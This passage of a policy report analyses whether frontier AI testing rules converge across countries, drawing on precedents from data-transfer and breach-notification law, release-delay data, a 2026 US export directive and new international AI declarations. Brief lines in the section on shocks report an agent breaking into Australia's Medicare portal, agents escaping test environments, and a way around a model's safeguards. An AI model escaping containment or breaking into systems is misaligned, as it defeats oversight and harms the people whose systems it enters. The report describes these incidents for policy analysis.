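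The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, added a special court where Europeans can challenge US surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul it. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case on September 3, 2025, and Latombe appealed in October (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that his type of lawsuit required him to prove that the decision approving the framework affected him directly, as well as that it was wrong. The Court of Justice might therefore reject the appeal without deciding whether the framework is valid, so a forecast about the case should state in advance how that outcome would count.

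A newer threat to the framework is the US Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC, which enforces much of it, can no longer be independent of the president. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), from Schrems' campaign group noyb, argues that the ruling has major implications for transfers. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that officials on both sides see no threat to the framework's validity. Those officials run the framework and would be expected to defend it, but judges will decide whether it is valid.

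Between July 2000 and early December 2026, one of the three EU–US data-transfer arrangements was in force about 86 percent of the time, but the Court of Justice struck down both of the arrangements it has ruled on. A forecaster would therefore need separate probabilities for whether any arrangement will be in force on a given date and whether a particular one will survive its next lawsuit. During the gaps, companies kept transferring data by switching to standard contracts, which carried some legal risk. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under such contracts.

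The EU's Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's Safe Harbor decision in 2015 and its Privacy Shield decision in 2020, both of which had allowed transfers of personal data to the United States. The cases began with a complaint by one person, Max Schrems, and neither the Commission nor the US government wanted the annulments. The same court could review a Commission decision to accept American test results for AI models.

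### One deadline, many triggers

The duty to report data breaches began in the United States, where California passed the first such law in 2002. The best-known deadline comes from the GDPR, which requires a company to tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Nobody appears to have counted how many countries use a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to a regulator. Seven of 17 G20 jurisdictions have adopted it: the EU, Britain, India (which is still phasing it in), Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey. This count treats the EU as one jurisdiction and leaves out the African Union. Brazil allows three working days, and Japan expects a first report within three to five days. Australia, Canada and South Africa require prompt reports without fixing a number of hours. Outside the G20, Malaysia has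 adopted the 72-hour deadline, as has the Philippines, according to Asia Law Network.

Suppose a company loses an unencrypted laptop holding the names and home addresses of 600 customers. If the customers live in the EU, the company must report the loss to the regulator within 72 hours unless it can show that harm is unlikely. In Singapore it must report because more than 500 people are affected, but it has three days from when it concludes that the breach is reportable, which may be weeks after the loss. In South Korea it must tell the customers within 72 hours but need not tell the regulator, because fewer than 1,000 people are affected, the data isn't sensitive and nobody hacked a system. New York and Illinois have the same kind of mismatch between their 72-hour deadlines for AI incidents.

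The contents of the reports differ too. The EU requires the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences, the remedy and a contact. India's rules also require any findings about who caused the breach and an account of the notices sent to the people affected. A company could use one draft as the basis for both reports but would have to complete each separately.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches may soon change. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* mentions proposed GDPR reforms, one of which would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues described the proposals as still under discussion in July 2026. If the EU adopts this change, every country that copied the 72-hour deadline will differ from the EU until it amends its own law.

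### Export controls and certificates

China controls data exports case by case. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes three routes: a government security assessment, a standard contract and, most recently, certification. Since 2024 the choice has depended mainly on volume. A company exporting ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year needs no procedure. It needs a contract or certificate for up to a million people, and a security assessment above that. Sensitive data has stricter limits. China keeps no list of approved countries, so another government can't get unrestricted transfers for its companies by improving its data-protection law.

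Some countries require data to stay within their borders, a policy called localization. Since 2015 Russia has made companies store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to do so. The United States, which long campaigned against such barriers, now restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data to countries it regards as adversaries, including China.

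The main American-backed alternative to the EU's system is the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which grew out of a 2005 framework by APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Companies can have an approved body certify that they meet common privacy requirements. The rules began operating in 2011. Since 2022 a global forum has run them, and its nine member economies include the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea. *The European model*, by the French regulator CNIL, stresses that both countries and companies join voluntarily.

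Canada, Japan and South Korea therefore belong to both systems. The EU allowed this for Japan on condition that European data not be passed on to countries without the same level of protection, so a certificate under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules isn't enough for such transfers. A country can belong to two blocs at once if its companies keep the data covered by each bloc's rules separate.

### Whether companies applied the GDPR worldwide

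Companies might apply EU rules to all their customers because one set of practices is cheaper than several, an argument that the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Some did, including Microsoft, which announced in 2018 that it would extend the GDPR's main rights to its customers everywhere. Early evidence from privacy policies also suggested that companies were applying EU rules globally. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) tested policies against seven of the GDPR's requirements, and on average 59.3 percent of the EU policies and 58.2 percent of the global ones passed. But a privacy policy records a company's promises, which are easy to change.

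For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to trackers, outside companies that record what visitors do. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere averaged 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. Cookie banners appeared in all ten countries on 119 sites (28 percent), in none on 97, and in only two or three countries on most of the rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the Brussels effect is moderate and that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe.

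This is better evidence than the privacy policies, but it covers only one practice, which a site can easily vary by visitor location. AI developers can also switch features off by country, but training a separate model for each market would cost far more.

Copying the law didn't bring the same results either. South Korea requires consent before tracking, as the EU does, but 75.9 percent of popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8 percent showed a cookie banner. In Germany, where Yu and colleagues rate enforcement as high, 44.6 percent of popular local sites connected to at least one tracker.

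### Counting the cases

Governments mostly copied the GDPR without negotiating, so only a few episodes fit the form used for product safety and finance. One is Convention 108, a 1981 Council of Europe treaty that was the first binding agreement on data protection and is open to countries outside Europe. Another is Australia, whose law the EU's advisers examined in 2001 and found insufficient. The three American arrangements share a row because they involve the same two parties.

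| Attempt | First talks | First use | Years | Highest level | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | 1976 | 1985 | 9 | 2 | None |
| Cross-Border Privacy Rules | By 2005 | 2011 | At least 6 | 3 | None |
| EU–US data transfers | 1998 | 2000 | 2 | 4 | Annulled in 2015 and 2020, replaced each time |
| EU–Japan adequacy | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | 4 | None |
| EU–South Korea adequacy | 2017 | 2021 | 5 | 4 | None |
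| EU–Brazil adequacy | 2018 or later | 2026 | Under 8 | 4 | None |
| EU–Australia adequacy | 2001 | Not yet | 25 so far | 2 | None |

Four of the seven attempts (57 percent) reached recognition within ten years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 84 percent. At least three did so within six years. A generous scorer could give the Cross-Border Privacy Rules a 4, since Japan and Singapore accept the certificates as grounds for sending data abroad. The rate would be higher if the sample included the EU's other adequacy decisions and lower if it included unanswered requests.

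Across the data-protection, product-safety and financial cases, 11 of 25 attempts reached recognition within ten years (44 percent), including seven within six years (28 percent). Twelve eventually reached it, but three of those later lost it at least once: Swiss medical devices, Swiss stock exchanges and American data transfers. None of the three lost it because a product, an exchange or a company had failed.

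For two countries that have similar laws but haven't begun talks, a better starting point is the 11 percent of countries with EU adequacy, a share that took 25 years to reach.

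## Why governments copy or reject each other's AI rules

Cars, banks and privacy provide base rates for how often rules converge. To adjust them for AI, a forecaster has to know why governments copy or reject foreign rules. Five mechanisms matter for AI testing: the influence of a large market, shared authors, dependence on foreign models, competition to have the lightest rules, and shocks. So far, shared authors explain the similarity between American and European laws better than the EU's market does, and fear of losing American models is a main obstacle to a testing law in Britain.

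### The pull of a large market

In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect", naming it after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers couldn't give up so large a market, so they built cleaner cars, and other states then adopted those limits. German carmakers that already met California's limits supported stricter ones in Europe, which would cost their French and Italian rivals more.

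In Anu Bradford's Brussels effect, the large market is the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote in 2022, distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere. In the de jure form, other governments pass similar laws. The de facto form is more likely under five conditions, which frontier models meet to different degrees:

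- The market is too valuable to abandon. The EU's is, for most developers.
- The rules are stricter than elsewhere on at least one point. The EU covers more models and more kinds of risk than any American state, though California demands more publicity.
- The regulator can write workable rules and enforce them. This is doubtful for an evaluation unit that had 36 staff when enforcement began.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
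- Selling two versions costs more than selling one. Siegmann and Anderljung point to changes that a developer must make early in building a product, which would force it to maintain two systems in parallel.

The cost of making a second version matters most for testing. A website can switch off trackers only for visitors from Germany, but a developer that tests its model for the EU has also tested the model that Texans use. Texans benefit fully only if the company releases the model everywhere at once. If it launches in the United States in March and in Europe in April, after finishing its tests, Americans will have had an untested model for a month. Reports don't spread this way, because a company can file one with the EU's AI Office without publishing it.

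### Whether companies release one model worldwide

AI companies mostly release their products in the EU and Britain without delay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the British AI policy research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

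GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data-protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the 68. The delays also became rarer over time. From January to May 2026, companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, although the Act's testing duties had applied since August 2025.

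This suggests that the EU's testing duties are light enough for companies to accept. But the data stop before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so they cover only a period when nobody could enforce the duties. Release dates also don't show whether a company improved its safeguards because of EU law or would have done so anyway.

Evidence for the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU law, is mixed. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU law to spread further than American or Chinese law, and thought China was more likely than the United States to copy it. For frontier models, the reverse happened. China wrote its own rules before the EU had finished the AI Act, while three American states adopted duties close to the EU's. But the forecast was about the Commission's 2021 draft, which focused on high-risk applications such as hiring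 software. Those rules don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to judge that part of the forecast.

Within the United States, Dunne expects developers to follow the strictest state rule wherever their customers are, something like Vogel's original California effect. Dunne's precedent is that companies applied the GDPR worldwide, but evidence on website trackers suggests that many did not. The argument is stronger for testing than for trackers, since a developer can't cheaply offer a tested model in Illinois and an untested one in Ohio.

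### Shared authors

CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules mainly to the experts, such as Yoshua Bengio, and companies that worked on both, rather than to the Brussels effect. Many campaign groups also worked on both, some funded by the same philanthropists, and state lawmakers coordinated their bills with one another.

The same experts can shape rules in several governments only if few people have the expertise, the governments are drafting at about the same time, and drafters let outsiders take part. All three conditions held for AI in the EU and the American states, but not in China, where regulators wrote their own rules. CSIS notes that developing countries were absent too.

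Both accounts predict similar laws. They differ on the details:

| What to look at | If the EU's market is the cause | If shared authors are the cause | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a feature first appears | In EU law | Anywhere in the group | The compute threshold came from Washington, and companies promised safety frameworks before the AI Act passed |
| Which features spread | Whatever the EU demands of products sold there | What the shared experts and companies accept | Safety frameworks spread to American states, but duties on manipulation and fundamental rights did not |
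| Who copies | Governments that trade heavily with the EU | Governments that consult the same people | American states did, but China, a large trading partner, did not |
| What happens if the EU relaxes its rules | Companies and copying governments relax theirs | Little changes elsewhere | Not yet known |

The first three rows support the explanation that the rules had shared authors. The EU's market has had little time to have an effect, though, and a fair test of its influence would need several years of fines or withdrawn models. A third possibility is that governments facing the same problem independently reached the same answers. That is plausible for a duty to assess risks, but less so for a specific number like 10^26 FLOP, which appears in both South Korea's rules and President Biden's 2023 order.

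Test methods can also spread through shared software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, a free testing program from Britain's AISI. Shared software could align results more than a written guide does because it comes with default settings. Differing settings caused most of the gap between the three institutes' math scores in 2024.

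When the same people help write laws in several jurisdictions, it is easier to produce similar statutes because governments don't have to negotiate. But the drafters don't control how regulators enforce the laws, and they can't make one government accept another's test results. A forecaster can therefore expect more laws like California's without raising the probability of mutual recognition by much.

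### Dependence on foreign models

Britain has no company that builds leading general-purpose models, so it has to import them. On December 6, 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a law on frontier AI could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent testing before release and said that no single country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

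A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

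Parliament can regulate AI sales in Britain, but it can't make a company sell there, so the effect of a British test depends on how much business a company would give up to avoid it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic study of British AI policy, warns that companies may leave if Britain imposes requirements they don't already meet, and that this risk may grow if the Trump administration treats foreign rules on American models as overreach.

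The access argument is therefore strong against a new test that only Britain requires but weak against one that companies already run for the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* favors aligning British rules with the EU's requirements and with the promises companies made in Seoul.

Past releases suggest that the usual drawback of regulation is delay. GovAI found that Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could use the model through its developer interface from the start. Meta's record shows that a company may also forgo part of a market, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's.

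Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, writes that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned within 17 days of the White House's September request to keep new models from the institute. A statutory right of access would protect AISI from a reluctant company but not from an American government order.

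The government's position is also less settled than Reynolds suggested. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause could cover developers whose models energy companies or data centers depend on. Smith objects that it could slow British access to models and that Parliament had little time to examine it. A forecast about a "British testing law" needs to specify whether powers like these would count.

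### The June 2026 directive

The US government, not foreign regulation, caused the longest interruption of 2026. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

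The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the use of export controls unprecedented.

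Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a review. They had lasted 18 days. On July 1, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that users of each model should soon regain access.

British users lost Fable along with everyone else, even though Britain had no testing law and AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before launch. So holding back on regulation didn't protect their access. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation. The episode does support one of Reynolds's points, that access depends on decisions made elsewhere. A minister might reasonably fear that a British law would give Washington another reason to interrupt access.

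Importing countries could respond by copying American rules, and the US government would be unlikely to object. They could also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once people have downloaded them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects these models to spread faster because of their low cost, but warns that they are difficult to control after release. A country that relied on them would have secure access, but there would be almost nobody it could require to test them.

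The directive may also have made developers more willing to accept legislation. In the same statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would bring American law closer to EU law, which gives the EU the power to restrict a model.

### Lighter rules as an advantage

Governments may also relax their rules to attract investment. If others follow for fear of losing out, the rules converge on weak requirements. But this competition works only when a company can escape a rule by moving, and testing rules mostly apply where a model is sold. A developer that moves from Paris to Austin must still meet the AI Act's testing duties for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that it offers in France.

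The United States has gone furthest in this direction. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration attacked "red tape and onerous regulation" and proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, according to CSIS. State legislatures still introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Dunne's count.

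European governments have relaxed other rules more than those on frontier testing. The AI Omnibus left the frontier testing duties alone but delayed the rules on high-risk applications, where compliance looked expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Commission estimate that the original AI Act proposal would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in a high-risk system, and a study for the Commission that put the added cost as high as 17 percent of development costs. Euronews (2026) reported in July that the European Parliament was considering a separate Digital Omnibus to make data rules easier for AI developers.

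Rivalry with China doesn't always produce lighter rules. The administration that fought state testing laws also cut off all foreign users' access to two American models. It wanted to place few requirements on developers at home while tightly controlling who could use their most dangerous products.

### Shocks

A new capability or an accident can move a government that had resisted regulation for years. Several such events in 2026 prompted a policy response, though not always a law:

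| Event | Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability | June: executive order on government testing before release | Voluntary |
| By June 12: the US government learns of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | June 12: directive on foreign access | Lifted June 30 |
| September 10: Australia learns that an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal | November 10: government accepts 18 recommendations and plans a regulator | No law yet |
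| 2026: agents escape test environments and enter government systems | November 18: British committee calls for legislation to close ten gaps | Minister opposes a testing duty |

Mythos had the clearest effect, because it changed the position of an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which future models with security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes this interest in mandatory review as brief, and the final order left participation to the companies, so policy moved about halfway toward mandatory review.

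In both the Mythos and Medicare cases, the government announced its response about two months after learning of the event. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that announcements come quickly and binding law much later, if at all. In Britain, the committee said that agent incidents had damaged public trust, but Reynolds rejected a testing duty within three weeks because the fear of losing access outweighed the shock, at least for the moment.

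Shocks have done more to make governments stricter than to make their rules alike, because each government used the tools it already had. The United States used export law and voluntary agreements, while Australia planned a new regulator. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors were able to agree on common rules within about two years, partly because the Basel Committee already existed to write them. The network of AI institutes has members who could write a common test quickly, but it has no mandate to propose laws.

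### What great-power interests predict

These mechanisms can have opposite effects, and a theory of which governments prevail helps to combine them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner set out such a theory in *All Politics Is Global* and summarized it in Cato Unbound (2007). He argued that governments with large markets, which in 2007 meant the United States and the EU, set the rules that others follow. He also argued that agreement between these great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules.

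*A Typology of Global Governance Processes*, a chapter of the book, turns this into four outcomes, depending on whether the great powers agree with one another and whether other governments agree with them. The last column applies these outcomes to AI.

| Great powers | Other governments | Predicted outcome | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Harmonized standards: everyone adopts one rule | What an incident report should contain |
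| Agree | Object | Club standards: the great powers write rules in a small group and press others to follow | Tests for help with weapons and hacking, if the US and EU both require them |
| Disagree | Support one side or the other | Rival standards: each great power recruits followers | Tests for political content, manipulation and harm to rights |
| Disagree | Object to the great powers too | Sham standards: governments sign a text that nobody monitors or enforces | Guaranteed access to foreign models |

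Drezner's example of club standards is finance, where a few rich countries agreed on bank rules and investors pressed others to adopt them. His example of rival standards is genetically modified food, which the United States accepted far more readily than the EU did, so other countries had to choose a side.

Frontier testing doesn't fit neatly into one of the theory's categories. Washington and Brussels both want to know whether a model can help make a weapon, and the largest developers already test for that, so agreeing would require little change. They disagree about manipulation and rights. If Congress passed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the theory would predict a club for testing dangerous capabilities. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, rival standards would be more likely, with the EU trying to recruit South Korea, Britain and others.

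The theory has a weakness when applied to AI. It measures power by the size of a country's market, but in June 2026 the United States exercised power as a supplier. Measured by supply, the leading powers are the United States and China, and the EU is mainly a customer that can set conditions of sale. Including China makes a single club much less likely, because Chinese tests look for different failures and the United States treats its own cyber tests as secret.

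Drezner's approach also takes each government's interests as given, but American policy on testing before release changed within weeks of Mythos. A forecaster has to predict American interests before using the table, and those interests are probably the least certain input.

Agreement between Washington and Brussels would also make it easier for importers like Britain to require testing. If both required an independent test before release, developers would have to run it whether or not they sold in Britain. A British law that accepted the same test would then give them little reason to leave, and most of Reynolds's objection would no longer apply.

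## Government agreements and the blocs that could form

Between July and November 2026, governments signed four agreements on AI that could lead to blocs. The members appear to form a loose core of American allies and European states and a separate group around China. Two of the agreements call for testing before release, and the United States signed neither. The only treaty among the four sets up an organization in Shanghai and has no known testing requirement.

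| Agreement | Signatories | Legal force | Testing and evaluation | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary for companies | Internal and outside testing | Companies share reports |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, the US, Britain, Canada, Japan and others | Binding once ratified | Testing before first use, where appropriate | General exchange of information |
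| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founders, at least 37 by the end of July | Treaty | General aim of safe AI | None known |
| Finland–Norway call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Appeal | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Announcement | None known | Channel between the governments |
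| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Declaration | Common standards, comparable results | Common classification, early warnings |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 countries | Declaration | None known | None known |

### From "mandatory" to "where appropriate"

On September 21, Finland and Norway made the clearest demand for testing. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they and their co-signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability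 threshold.

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a longer and softer text. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call as groundwork but drops its demand for mandatory testing. In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing arrangements. They also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

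The Paris signatories went further on evaluation methods than anyone had in September. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and benchmarking tools. They want the network of AI institutes to help make results comparable across regions. If they follow through, this would be real progress toward shared test methods, the third level of convergence. They also recognized the value of classifying incidents in a common way and of sharing warning signs before serious harm occurs, which would include some near misses that California's rules leave out, but they promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

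The French campaign group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. (Stanciuc counted six signatory countries. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.)

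Britain could sign the agreement in November and reject a testing law in December without contradicting itself, because the signatories committed themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A country without such standards has little to enforce. The word "recognized" also allows an authority to adopt a foreign standard, though not necessarily to accept a foreign test result.

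Less than a month after the signing, there were few visible results. Norway announced on the day of the meeting that it would make frontier AI safety its top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). A regional standard is conceivable, since six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed the September call, but six of the eight are EU members and have to apply the EU's AI Act anyway.

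### Shanghai and San Francisco

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On the same day, a conference in Shanghai released an action plan, published in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan describes AI as an international public good and calls for a system for testing AI risks and for governments to share information about threats. No country formally announced that it would join the organization until countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

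The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the founding agreement a treaty. The objectives listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) begin with wider cooperation and better access to AI technology and services.

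Members probably joined mainly for access, since few of them build advanced models. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization does not appear to have issued a testing standard yet. If it did, members could adopt Chinese tests without having helped write them, much as many countries copied the EU's privacy law.

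The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 came out of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, none of them on testing models. They cover pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in industry, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

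The declaration could still affect testing. Its definition of sensitive technology includes knowledge that would give a hostile state a military advantage. A set of tests for hacking or weapons ability might well qualify, which would give members a reason to share it with one another and keep it from everyone else. But the working group on pro-innovation policy could discourage members from making tests compulsory.

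### The Council of Europe, the G7 and the UN

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding agreement that deals directly with testing. It obliges its parties to require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate". It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

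The Council of Europe's AI convention sets only loose requirements. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it has no compute threshold and doesn't single out frontier models. Governments may leave out activities that protect national security, and they can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it as a treaty. EU members mostly take part through the EU, whose AI Act already goes further on frontier models.

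The G7 relies on companies to apply its 2023 code of conduct, which asks developers to test models before release, partly with outside testers, and to share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has published developers' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply the code. This lets readers compare the answers, but no one grades them the way the Basel Committee grades banking rules.

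In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Their mandate excludes military AI and neither can make rules, but the panel could give countries outside the institute network a common account of the risks. The Security Council discussed AI on September 23, 2026, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian call, but the institution that the call proposed does not exist.

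### Who belongs to what

The next table covers the four new agreements and the institute network. It shows the 16 jurisdictions that appear in at least two of the five.

| Jurisdiction | Finland–Norway call | Paris | San Francisco | Institute network | Shanghai organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Britain | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
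| Japan | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Singapore | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| EU | Yes | | | Yes | |
| France | | Yes | | Yes | |
| Kenya | Yes | | | Yes | |
| South Korea | | | Yes | Yes | |
| United States | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Bahrain | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | | | |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | | | | Yes |

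Another 14 countries appear in only one of the first four columns:

- Finland–Norway call: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain and Turkey.
- Paris: Sierra Leone.
- San Francisco: India, Israel and Qatar.

China appears only in the Shanghai organization, along with Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and others.

Any two of the first four groups share between two and six members, but of the 30 jurisdictions in those groups, only Kazakhstan is among the 19 members of the Shanghai organization named by AsiaOne, Fudan University and the Chinese ministry. The overlap may be slightly larger, because AsiaOne mentions ten African founders without naming them, and Kenya, South Africa or Sierra Leone could be among them. Georgia also links the two sides, as it has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

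The signatories appear to form a core group with some loosely attached countries, and a second group that barely overlaps with it. Three blocs, with Europe and the United States each leading one, would fit the lists less well. Half of the San Francisco signatories (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) have also signed the Finland–Norway call or the Paris Declaration. If the United States and the European Union diverged on testing, these five would face the most pressure to choose between them.

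The overlap may grow. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a software-generated item based on other reports, says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign in San Francisco within days. This is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands among the coalition's members and the EU among its guests. If all four signed, eight of fourteen signatories would also have backed the call or the Paris Declaration.

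However, the agreements a country has signed are a poor guide to its testing laws. South Korea has one of the few binding testing requirements, yet it signed neither the call nor the Paris Declaration. Britain and Japan signed the declaration but require no tests. Grouping countries by signature would place Britain closer than South Korea to France, even though South Korea's rules are much closer to the EU's.

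### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China, which build nearly all frontier models, have signed no common text on testing them. In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September, after a summit, the US announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said they also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

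In an earlier attempt at dialogue, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before the Biden administration ended. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that narrow statements by leaders are easier to get than regular work between officials.

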